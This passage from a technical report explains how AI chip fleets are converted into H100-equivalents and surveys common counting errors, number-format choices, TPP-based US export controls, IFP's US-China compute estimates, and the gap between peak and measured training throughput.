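| Ascend 910C | 10,000 | 1,560–1,600 | 7,883 | 8,085 |
| Total | 75,000 | – | 26,182 | 28,810 |

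The company has between 26,200 and 28,800 H100-equivalents, or about 27,500 at the midpoint. The H20s are 40% of its chips but about 16% of its capacity. The 5,000 H800s are one in 15 of its chips and contribute more capacity than all the H20s.

Almost all of the spread comes from the 910B. The spread doesn't shrink as the company buys more of these chips, because a wrong specification affects every chip in the same way. Buying a mixture of subvariants would narrow the spread only if the analyst knew the proportions.

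The low and high totals assume that both Ascend specifications are at the same end of their ranges. Epoch AI instead uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI then reports the median and an interval that contains 90% of the results. If every value in the two ranges were equally likely, this fleet's interval would run from about 26,400 to 28,600, which is slightly narrower than the range between the low and high totals.

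A simulation of this kind includes the possibility that the 910C lacks a doubled INT8 rate only if the analyst adds it. Without the doubling, the 910Cs would contribute about 4,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,000, and the midpoint would fall to 23,500, well below the bottom of the interval. An analyst should therefore report the doubling assumption next to the total.

Unlike the company in this example, outsiders usually have to estimate how many chips there are, and errors in that estimate can matter more than the choice of specification. Epoch AI reviewed estimates of the number of 910Cs made in 2025 that range from about 300,000 to 653,000, a factor of more than two, while the two 16-bit specifications differ by less than 3%. Epoch AI settled on about 600,000 because SemiAnalysis, the source of the highest estimate, gave far more detail than the other sources.

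### What counts as one chip?

The chip count and the rate must refer to the same unit, and makers don't always count chips the same way. Each Blackwell GPU consists of two dies, separate pieces of silicon that NVIDIA joins in one package to work as a single processor. In its comparison of chip generations, NVIDIA lists two dies per GPU and gives the FP8 rate for the whole package.

In October 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a slide that put Blackwell shipments outside China at 6 million GPUs. According to the slide's small print, Blackwell has "2 GPUs per chip". Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting dies, and that NVIDIA had shipped 3 million GPUs in the usual sense, each a package of two dies. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per package, they amount to 7.6 million H100-equivalents. Counting 6 million dies at 1.26 each gives the same total, but mistakenly applying the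 package rate to each die gives 15.2 million.

NVIDIA also sells the GB200 Superchip, which combines two GPUs with a general-purpose processor. NVIDIA lists its sparse FP8 rate as 20 petaFLOP/s, so its dense rate is 10 petaFLOP/s, or 5.05 H100-equivalents. Applying this rate to each GPU would double a fleet's estimated capacity, while applying the rate of one GPU to each superchip would halve it.

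The same confusion can arise with Google's chips. Google names TPU v3 systems after their number of cores, and each chip has two cores, so a "v3-128" contains 64 chips. Each TPU v7 chip appears in software as two devices, one for each of its dies, so a four-chip machine shows eight devices. Google's peak of 4,614 trillion FLOP/s is for the whole chip, so multiplying it by the number of devices counts each chip twice. Amazon's Trainium2 has eight cores per chip, so counting cores as chips would make the result eight times too high.

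### The size of common errors

Most conversion errors change the result by a factor of about two, because they involve sparsity or pairs of dies, GPUs or cards.

| Error | Example | Wrong H100-equivalents | Correct H100-equivalents | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sparse rate by the H100's dense rate | one GB200 GPU | 5.05 | 2.53 | 2 times too high |
| Using the H100 PCIe as the reference | one GB200 GPU | 3.30 | 2.53 | 1.3 times too high |
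| Reading the H100 NVL pair as one card | one H100 NVL card | 2.00 | 0.84 | 2.4 times too high |
| Counting dies as GPUs | 3 million Blackwell GPUs | 15.2 million | 7.6 million | 2 times too high |
| Counting TPU cores as chips | one v3-128 system | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2 times too high |
| Using INT8 for Blackwell Ultra | one GB300 GPU | 0.08 | 2.53 | 30 times too low |

Using the PCIe version as the reference is the smallest of these errors, but it affects every chip because it makes the unit 24% smaller. It is also hard to notice because the ratios between the other chips stay correct.

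Mistaking the superchip's sparse 20 petaFLOP/s for the dense rate of one GPU compounds two errors and gives 10.1 H100-equivalents, four times the correct figure. Errors can also cancel, as when someone halves a sparse rate twice but counts dies as GPUs, so a plausible total doesn't prove that the steps were right. For Blackwell, a total far from 182 H100-equivalents per 72-GPU rack points to a mistake in the rate or the count.

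## What changes if another precision or weighting is used?

Epoch AI argues that the choice of precision rarely matters, which assumes that chips speed up by about the same factor whenever the bit length halves. Most chips do so between 16 and 8 bits. The assumption fails between 8 and 4 bits, because the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, while Blackwell Ultra runs three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8.

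### The same chips at 16, 8 and 4 bits

At 16 bits, the reference is the H100's dense rate of 989 trillion operations per second. The H100 has no 4-bit rate, so for 4 bits the table below uses its 8-bit rate of 1,979 trillion, which is its top speed even on a model with 4-bit weights. The table also uses the 8-bit rate for other chips without a faster 4-bit mode.

| Chip | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate | 4-bit rate | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits | H100e at 4 bits |
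|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 632 | 1,299 | – | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | – | 0.68 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Google TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | – | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| NVIDIA GB300, per GPU | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 7.58 |

The rates are dense and in trillions per second. A dash means that the maker lists no 4-bit rate above the 8-bit one.

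Using 16-bit instead of 8-bit precision hardly changes the H100-equivalents of the TPU v7 and Trainium2. The same is true of the A100, the H200 and AMD's MI300X, which, like the H100, run half as fast in 16 bits as in 8. The Chinese cloud company in the previous section's example would have practically the same total at 16 bits, between 26,200 and 28,800 H100-equivalents. For its Ascend 910Cs, though, that agreement is circular, because their 8-bit rate is assumed to be twice their 16-bit rate.

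The TPU v4 and Trainium3 break the pattern in opposite directions. Google gives the TPU v4 the same peak in BF16 and INT8, so the chip loses half its H100-equivalents when the comparison moves to 8 bits. Trainium3's H100-equivalents nearly double, because its 8-bit rate is 3.75 times its 16-bit rate. It is nearly twice as fast as Trainium2 at 8 bits but only slightly faster at 16. A developer who trains in BF16 would therefore get about half of Trainium3's 8-bit H100-equivalents.

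Measuring at 4 bits instead of 8 can greatly change a comparison between companies. Suppose one company has 100,000 GB300 GPUs and another has 100,000 TPU v7s. At 8 bits, the first has 253,000 H100-equivalents and the second has 233,000, so the first has 8% more. At 4 bits, the first has 758,000 and the second still has 233,000, so the first has 3.25 times as many. The actual size of the lead depends on how much of the companies' work can use 4-bit arithmetic.

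Integer formats also complicate the 4-bit comparison. NVIDIA's A100 can multiply 4-bit integers at 1,248 trillion operations per second, but NVIDIA dropped this mode from the H100. Counting it would raise the A100's ratio from 0.32 to 0.63, although few developers would consider 4-bit integers a substitute for NVFP4, especially in training.

### Total Processing Performance

US export law avoids the choice of a single format by weighting each operation by its length. The definition of Total Processing Performance (TPP) appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

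TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. Datasheets already include the factor of two, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the dense rate listed there. Doubling that rate again makes the TPP twice as high as it should be.

Several further rules settle cases that the formula leaves open:

- **Sparsity.** If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, the dense rate counts.
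- **Several formats.** If a chip gets different scores in different formats, the highest score counts.
- **Mixed lengths.** If the two numbers being multiplied differ in length, the longer one sets the bit length. Multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation is therefore an 8-bit operation.
- **Several processing units.** If a chip has more than one processing unit, their scores are added together.

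The H100 has practically the same TPP in its two main formats, 15,832 at 8 bits (1,979 × 8) and 15,830 at 16 bits (989.4 × 16). Any chip whose rate exactly doubles when the bit length halves has the same TPP in either format, so it doesn't matter which one the regulator looks at.

| Chip | Score at 16 bits | Score at 8 bits | Score at 4 bits | TPP | TPP relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
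| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 15,830 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,912 | 36,912 | – | 36,912 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,112 | 10,392 | – | 10,392 | 0.66 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 10,736 | 20,136 | – | 20,136 | 1.27 |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 2,200 | – | 4,400 | 0.28 |
| NVIDIA GB300, per GPU | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3.79 |

TPP uses the format in which each chip scores highest, so the TPU v4's TPP ratio equals its 16-bit ratio and Trainium3's equals its 8-bit ratio. The GB300's TPP ratio is 3.79, between its 8-bit ratio of 2.53 and its 4-bit ratio of 7.58, because TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one. Rubin's dense 4-bit rate is exactly twice its 8-bit rate, so its TPP is 140,000 in either format and its TPP ratio equals its 8-bit ratio of 8.8.

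In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the think tank Institute for Progress criticises TPP for treating rates in different formats as interchangeable, which it argues can mislead when the chips belong to different generations. The GB300 illustrates the objection. It can do 2.53 times as much arithmetic as an H100 on an 8-bit model, and up to 7.58 times as much on a model that runs entirely in 4 bits. Its TPP is 3.79 times the H100's, but its actual advantage matches that ratio only on some particular mixture of 8-bit and 4-bit work.

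This matters less to a regulator, who can't know which format a buyer will use. The rule to take the highest score also stops a designer from escaping a limit with a chip that is slow in one format and fast in another. An analyst estimating how much work a group of chips can do gets a better answer from the rate in the format the work uses.

### How export rules use TPP

The 2023 rule requires a licence to export a data-centre chip to China and many other countries if its TPP is 4,800 or more. This threshold is 0.30 of an H100's TPP. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, is just above the threshold.

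Buyers can get around a limit on single chips by ordering more chips that are each slightly slower, so the rule also restricts performance density. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic dies. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. A second category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

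NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. If its die is the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in the second category. The government later required a licence for the H20 anyway.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for somewhat faster chips. Officials now review applications to export certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000, or 1.33 H100s, and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

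| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 |

The Bureau names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The MI325X is so close to the TPP limit that officials may have set the limit with that chip in mind.

For some chips, the choice of format determines whether they fall under the limit. NVIDIA reportedly planned a chip for China, the B30A, with roughly half the performance of a B300. Half of the B300's 8-bit score is 20,000, which is under the limit, but half of its 4-bit score is 30,000. The rule counts the highest score, so the B30A would exceed the limit. It would also have failed a separate condition, that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

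Exporters also have to meet a quantity limit stated in TPP. The combined TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so this limits the number of chips sent to China and Macau to half the number shipped to those US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must check the specifications of each shipment, usually by testing a sample.

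### The limit on memory bandwidth

The Bureau gives no specific reason for adding a bandwidth limit, but the H20 suggests one. By TPP, the H20 is 0.15 of an H100. Yet according to IFP, it offers very competitive value for money in some kinds of inference, because generating text usually depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. The H20's bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, higher than the H100's. A limit on TPP alone could therefore let through a chip that has a low TPP but is still useful for inference.

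The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total bandwidth to include bandwidth to memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer can't lower the figure by moving memory to a separate part of the board. The total also includes bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches over a link to other devices, unless the exporter has already reported that traffic as interconnect bandwidth.

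### Limits on groups of chips

TPP is also a unit for whole fleets. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave most countries a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 49,900 H100s or 13,200 GB300s. Countries that made certain security commitments to the US government could receive up to twice that amount. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

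The rule that replaced it, in force since November 19, 2026, sets a much lower limit for a different purpose. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP. Sites that operate as one pool of computing count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips across several buildings. Computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks videos in an app, is exempt if the supplier files a report.

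ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts the limit to roughly 760 H100s, which matches 12 million ÷ 15,832 = 758. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the limit, and how many depends on the weighting. The limit equals 200 GB300s (fewer than three racks), but those GPUs provide only 505 H100-equivalents at 8 bits. If the Bureau had counted only 8-bit operations, a data centre could have offered 300 GB300s before reaching the limit.

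### Laws that give no precision

A legal limit in operations per second is much harder to apply when it doesn't specify a precision. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large computing clusters. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The order did not specify a bit length or mention sparsity.

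| Reading of 10²⁰ operations per second | H100s needed | GB300s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| Dense FP8 | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| Sparse FP8 | 25,300 | 10,000 |
| Dense NVFP4 | – | 6,700 |
| Sparse NVFP4 | – | 5,000 |

For H100s, the highest compute figure is four times the lowest. For GB300s it is eight times the lowest, and the gap would probably have kept growing as chipmakers added faster low-precision modes. A company with 60,000 H100s would have had to report its cluster if the threshold applied to FP8 performance, but not if it applied to BF16.

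The wording is ambiguous. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the highest rate on the datasheet, the sparse rate, while "for training AI" suggests a format that developers train in. In 2023 that was usually BF16, and sparsity was of little use in training. BF16 therefore seems the most natural reading for the time, though a company that wanted to be sure of complying would have had to use a higher rate.

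Stating the threshold in TPP would have removed the ambiguity. At 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second is 1.6 billion TPP, and at 8 bits it is 800 million. At 8 bits, the 2023 threshold for a single cluster would have been slightly more than the 790 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule later allocated to each country by default.

A law could also keep operations per second, but it would need to name a bit length, specify the dense rate, and explain how to treat chips that lack hardware for that length. Without that last rule, an old chip with no 8-bit mode would have no 8-bit rate to report.

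### A 21-fold or a 49-fold advantage?

The choice of precision matters most when one side owns most of the chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic. IFP considered a scenario in which the US exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. It estimated that the US would then obtain 21 times as much of the AI computing capacity produced in 2026 as China if Blackwell chips are counted at FP8, and 49 times as much if they are counted at FP4.

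IFP used a B300 running in FP8 as its unit of compute. In the low estimate, every chip counts at its 8-bit rate. In the high estimate, a B300 counts as three units, because its dense FP4 rate is three times its FP8 rate. China's total is the same in both estimates, since IFP assumed that Huawei's chips don't support 4-bit arithmetic and that China would have no Blackwell chips.

The US total less than triples, because only some of its chips can do 4-bit arithmetic. IFP attributed 63% of US production in 2026 to NVIDIA and treated all of it as FP4-capable. It attributed about 13% to Google's TPUs, which support 4-bit integers. IFP considered these useful for inference but not for training, so it counted roughly half of the TPU capacity, or 7% of the US total, as able to benefit. The remaining 30% stays at its 8-bit rate.

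These shares reproduce the published range. If NVIDIA's 63% counts three times, the TPUs' 7% counts twice and the remaining 30% counts once, the US total rises by a factor of 0.63 × 3 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.30 = 2.33. Multiplying 21 by 2.33 gives about 49.

In an earlier report, IFP used TPP and found a 31-fold advantage. Under TPP, a B300 counts for 1.5 times its 8-bit weight, so with the same shares the advantage would be about 28-fold. Other changes between the two reports could explain the small remaining difference.

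IFP points out that actual use would probably fall between the two ends of the range, because it expected US companies to do some of their work in 4 bits and the rest in longer formats. With the factor of 2.33, the advantage would be about 28-fold if the chips that support 4-bit arithmetic spent a quarter of their time on it, and 35-fold if they spent half.

In December 2025, IFP had good reasons to prefer the FP8 figure. It knew of no leading developer that had trained a large model using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has 4-bit weights, but some of its arithmetic uses more than 4 bits, so Blackwell chips have to run it at their 8-bit speed. Google and Anthropic relied largely on TPUs and Trainium chips, which do not support 4-bit training. NVIDIA has since trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in 4 bits. This makes the higher figure more plausible, but one developer's model is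 weak evidence about how the whole US fleet is used.

Some other assumptions matter as much as the number format. IFP put Chinese production of AI chips at 1% to 2% of US production in 2026 if the US and its allies keep restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment. By itself, that share would imply a US advantage of 50 to 100 times. The estimate of 21 to 49 times is lower, presumably because American companies also sell chips to other countries.

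IFP's scenarios with exports are less sensitive to precision. With unlimited H200 sales, the US advantage would shrink to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in one set of estimates and between 2.1 and 6.7 times in the other. IFP describes both sets as assuming FP4, but the first must be the FP8 set, because IFP introduces the second as the result of using more FP4. IFP's summary gives the lowest value as 1.2, not 1.3.

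The H200 is worth less to a Chinese buyer if its competitors can use 4-bit arithmetic. IFP estimates that, for the same money, an H200 cluster provides 70% as much computing as a B300 cluster running in FP8, but only 20% as much as one running in FP4.

The choice of precision also affects how quickly older chips appear to lose importance. IFP estimated that at the end of 2025, chips of the H100's generation would make up 35% of the combined 8-bit capacity of that generation and Blackwell. Blackwell chips are at least twice as fast at 4-bit precision as at 8-bit, so the older chips' share would be 21% or less on a 4-bit basis.

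### Rival definitions of the H100-equivalent

Analysts define H100-equivalents in different ways. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, converts chips by TPP, with an H100 at about 15,800. It excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,000 or a performance density below 4, each roughly a quarter of the H100's level. Epoch AI sets no such minimum for the chip families it tracks.

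| Definition | GB300 | TPU v4 | TPU v5e | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit rate | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Dense 8-bit rate (Epoch AI) | 2.53 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| TPP, with a minimum (Dean) | 3.79 | 0.28 | excluded | excluded |
| Dense 4-bit rate, or 8-bit if there is none | 7.58 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The minimum matters most for countries and companies with many weaker chips. IFP estimates that buyers had installed about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. Those chips amount to 218,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits, but none under Dean's definition. Excluding them makes some sense when forecasting the training of the most advanced models, but H20s are useful for inference, which is a reason to count them when estimating how many users a company can serve.

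Dean forecast that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. These totals cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's. A fleet of GB300s that Epoch AI would count as 10 million H100-equivalents would be 15 million by TPP. If the forecast for that fleet had been 20 million by TPP, half of the apparent 10 million gap between the forecast and Epoch AI's count would come from the difference in definitions.

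Dean defined the unit by TPP but predicted Rubin's performance in FP16, at 6,000 trillion operations per second, or about six times an H100. If speed scaled inversely with bit length, that prediction would imply a TPP of 96,000. NVIDIA's published 8-bit and 4-bit rates both give 140,000, so Rubin turned out almost 50% faster by TPP than Dean expected.

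## How much of the peak do chips deliver in training?

Every definition of the H100-equivalent relies on peak rates from datasheets, but no chip trains at its peak. An H100 reaches roughly two thirds of its dense FP8 peak in large matrix multiplications, and a smaller share over a whole training run. These losses distort comparisons between chips only if some chips lose a larger share of their peak than others. If every chip delivered half of its peak, a chip rated at 2 H100-equivalents would still do twice as much work as an H100.

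### From the datasheet to the training run

The H100's specified peak in BF16 is 989 trillion operations per second. It sustains about 720 trillion in tests of matrix multiplication alone, and about 400 trillion is common over a training run. Around the launch of AMD's MI300X, SemiAnalysis wrote that NVIDIA's chips frequently reached 40% of their peak in training, while AMD's reached less than 30%.

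The middle figure depends on which matrices the tester chooses. *Posts by Evan Masters*, on AMD's developer blog, defines "max-achievable FLOPs" as the highest rate a GPU sustains across a range of matrix sizes. In October 2026, Masters added "typical attained FLOPs", an average over a representative set of multiplications. The set is chosen before the test, so the tester can't search for a shape that suits the chip but that a real model may never use.

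### Measured matrix throughput

In *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) of SemiAnalysis timed matrix multiplications of five shapes used in training a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They filled the matrices with random numbers from a bell curve, which resemble real weights and activations. They cleared the chip's cache between repetitions and took the median speed. A popular rival benchmark didn't clear the cache, so some inputs were already in fast on-chip memory, and it reported the fastest repetition.

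*Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports measurements from November 2026 on the MI300A, a relative of the MI300X with three quarters as many compute units.

| Chip | Format | Specified dense peak | Measured rate | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | BF16 | 989 | 720 | 73% |
| NVIDIA H100 | FP8 | 1,979 | 1,280 | 65% |
| AMD MI300X | BF16 | 1,307 | 620 | 47% |
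| AMD MI300X | FP8 | 2,615 | 990 | 38% |
| AMD MI300A | FP16 | 981 | 565 | 58% |
| AMD MI300A | FP8 | 1,961 | 1,080 | 55% |

Rates are in trillions of operations per second. The MI300A rates are the highest measured on that chip, so they aren't strictly comparable with the medians for the other two chips. The H100 ran publicly released software, while the MI300X used a custom build from an AMD engineer and was slower without it.

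NVIDIA's newer chips also fall well short of their peaks. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) uses short formats to imitate 64-bit arithmetic on Blackwell GPUs. Its FP8 multiplications reached at least half of the specified peak. On the B300, its 4-bit multiplications reached less than a third of the peak with one software library and 52% at best with another. At 52% of its peak of 15,000 trillion operations per second, the B300's 4-bit rate would be about 6 times the H100's measured FP8 rate. The ratio between the two chips' specified peaks is 7.6.

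### Where the speed goes

**Power and clock speed.** *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that even at moderate utilisation, the H100 drew close to 700 watts, the limit at which its clock slows. This helps explain why chips multiply matrices of random numbers more slowly than matrices of zeros. In earlier tests with zeros, the H800 PCIe exceeded 95% of its peak.

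*Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) measured how much each source of delay slowed operations when eight MI300Xs trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights in BF16. It multiplied the time an operation would take at peak speed by a factor for each source. For example, if a slow clock added 40%, idle matrix units added 20% and competition with communication added 10%, the operation would take 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ 1.85 times as long, and the chip would deliver 54% of its peak.

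Clock speed was the largest cause of the gap in Kurzynski and colleagues' tests, and it also depended on software. A newer version of the program that divides the model among GPUs raised the average clock speed by 20% to 25% at the same power. They suspect that steadier memory use left more power for computing.

**Matrix shapes.** A GPU divides the output matrix into tiles and gives each core one tile at a time. An H100 has 132 cores, so it finishes 132 tiles in one round. With 133 tiles it needs a second round, in which 131 cores are idle, and the chip delivers only about half of its peak. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes software for AMD's GPUs that divides the work more finely to reduce this waste.

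TPUs have a similar problem with narrow matrices. According to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, recent TPUs work best when matrix dimensions are multiples of 256. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses a dimension of 64 in its attention calculation. The chip pads each group of 64 values with 192 zeros, so at most a quarter of the multiplications along that dimension are useful.

**Work other than matrix multiplication.** In the Llama test, ordinary matrix multiplications took only about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes. Most of the rest went to attention and to simpler operations such as normalisation, which use the matrix units less or not at all.

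Chips that train a model together must regularly exchange weights and gradients. Programs overlap this communication with computation, but both use the same hardware, which slows the computation. When a few GPUs happened to avoid the overlap, they finished one large multiplication 15% to 20% sooner than the median.

The links between chips can also differ more than their specifications suggest. The H100 and the MI300X both have about 450 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the other GPUs in a server, in each direction. Two H100s can use all of it to exchange data, because a switch connects them. The MI300X divides its bandwidth among seven fixed links, so two MI300Xs can exchange only 64 gigabytes per second. When Patel and colleagues trained models across two servers, the H100s were 10% to 25% faster.

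A long run also loses time to broken hardware, stalled networks and restarts from saved copies of the model. Google Cloud uses the term "goodput" for the rate of computation that advances training. If a cluster runs at 40% utilisation but loses a tenth of its time to failures and repeated work, its average over the whole period is 36%.

### Do other chips fall further short than the H100?

The MI300X counts as 1.32 H100-equivalents by specified peak, but in 2024 its measured FP8 rate was only 0.77 of the H100's. A company with 100,000 of the chips would have had 132,000 H100-equivalents by specified peak and 77,000 by measured matrix throughput.

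A small part of the difference comes from how the makers define the peak. AMD's figure assumes the MI300X's maximum clock speed. NVIDIA's figure for the H100 corresponds to 1.83 GHz, although the chip can briefly run at 1.98 GHz. Using the higher clock would raise the H100's specified peak by about 8% without making the chip any faster.

Software was the larger problem. With AMD's public software releases, the MI300X trained all four of Patel and colleagues' test models more slowly than the H100. With an unfinished build that AMD supplied just before publication, the MI300X was faster than the H100 in BF16 on two Llama models but remained slower on the other two. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) found that the MI300X was still generally slower than the H100 at training image models, and attributed this largely to less mature software.

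The MI300A results suggest a smaller gap in matrix multiplication. At FP8, the chip counts as 0.99 H100-equivalents by peak rate and 0.84 by measured rate, if the H100's 2024 result still holds. NVIDIA's software has probably improved since then too, which would widen the gap again.

Meta has made AMD's newer MI350X train models about as fast as NVIDIA's B200 in production. The MI350X has a specified BF16 peak of 2,300 trillion FLOP/s, almost the same as the B200's 2,250 trillion. Zhang and colleagues report that across a set of Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, the MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's training throughput. Meta trains such models on tens of thousands of MI350Xs.

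That result agrees with the peak figures partly because several differences cancelled out. The MI350X was worse at matrix multiplication, since it has no hardware for the TF32 format and its software handles irregular shapes less well. But it has 1.6 times as much memory, which let Meta process more data at once and recompute fewer intermediate results. Meta also ran the MI350X at up to 1,000 watts but limited the B200 to 750 watts, below the usual 1,000, so that it could be air-cooled.

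The result also took a lot of engineering. Adapting the models and software made training up to 1.5 times as fast as it was with code ported directly from NVIDIA's chips. AMD employees helped write the paper, and few buyers could expect as much help from AMD. For a company that runs AMD chips with standard software, the 8-bit peak probably still overstates training capacity relative to the H100.

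*An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* found that Intel's Gaudi 2, by contrast, came closer to its specified FP8 peak than the H100 did. That peak is 865 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.44 H100-equivalents, a figure that therefore understates what the Gaudi 2 can do in matrix multiplication. The difference was greatest for small matrices, and with matrices about 1,000 wide, the Gaudi 2 was faster than the H100.

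The size of the shortfall is uncertain for Huawei's Ascend 910B because Huawei has never published the chip's specifications. Published outside estimates of its peak range from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) uses the highest. If a test measured 240 trillion FLOP/s, the chip would be at 60% of its peak by the highest estimate and 86% by the lowest.

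Google Cloud recommends testing sustained matrix throughput on TPUs and their rivals, and gives an example with two hypothetical chips. One has a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s and the other 2,000 trillion, but both deliver 1,800 trillion. An analyst who used the peaks would credit the first chip with 25% more capacity than the second. Because the chips are hypothetical, the example doesn't show whether real TPUs deliver a larger share of their peak than GPUs do.

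### What utilisation is measured against

Because utilisation is a share of a peak, the figure means little unless its source also names that peak. Suppose a training run achieves 400 trillion operations per second on each H100:

| Peak used as the denominator | Trillions per second | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 989 | 40% |
| Dense FP8 | 1,979 | 20% |
| Sparse FP8 | 3,958 | 10% |

Researchers usually report model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which counts only the operations the model requires. For each weight and token, the forward pass needs one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, and the backward pass needs four operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight and token, plus the attention calculation.

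Some programs save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass. The chip then does about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, but MFU doesn't count the extra two. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations per second this way, MFU includes only 300 trillion of them.

Sources also disagree about how much of the attention calculation to count. A language model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so it needs only about half of the full attention calculation. Patel and colleagues count only the part the model needs, while some programs count all of it.

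The utilization figure for DeepSeek-V3's FP8 training depends on how much of attention is counted and which peak is used. Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion operations per second on each H800 when they count only the necessary half of the attention operations, and 432 trillion when they count all of them. They divide by the chip's BF16 peak and get 39% and 44%, but the same rates are only 19% and 22% of its dense FP8 peak.

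The total GPU time gives a rough check on the figure of 385 trillion operations per GPU per second. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours for initial training, and each of the 14.8 trillion tokens passed through about 37 billion weights. At six operations per weight per token, this comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 343 trillion per GPU per second. This estimate is lower mainly because the formula leaves out attention.

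DeepSeek's FP8 run therefore did about as much model arithmetic per chip as a run at the 40% utilization that SemiAnalysis described as frequent on NVIDIA's chips. FP8 may still have helped, because other factors could have slowed the run. Mixture-of-experts models require more communication than ordinary ones, and the H800's links are slower than the H100's. A fair test would compare both formats on the same model and hardware.

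In DeepL's comparison, FP8 made training 50% faster. If the BF16 run had reached 40% of the BF16 peak, the FP8 run would have reached 60% of that peak, but only 30% of the FP8 peak, which is twice as high. Utilisation would therefore have fallen even though the model trained faster. On the MI300A, a language model's training step ran only 1.15 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, apparently because converting numbers between formats took up much of the time saved.

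### Estimating training compute from hardware

Analysts often estimate the total number of operations in a training run from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds. For 10,000 H100s at "40% utilisation", the result depends on which peak the analyst uses:

| Peak | Rate per H100 at 40% (trillions per second) | Training compute (operations) |
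|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 396 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Dense FP8 | 792 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Sparse FP8 | 1,583 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

The right peak is the one the developer used to calculate the utilisation, which isn't always the peak of the training format. The first row is correct for a BF16 run with utilisation stated in the usual way, and for an FP8 run if the developer divided by the BF16 peak, as DeepSeek did. The second row applies only if the developer achieved 40% of the dense FP8 peak.

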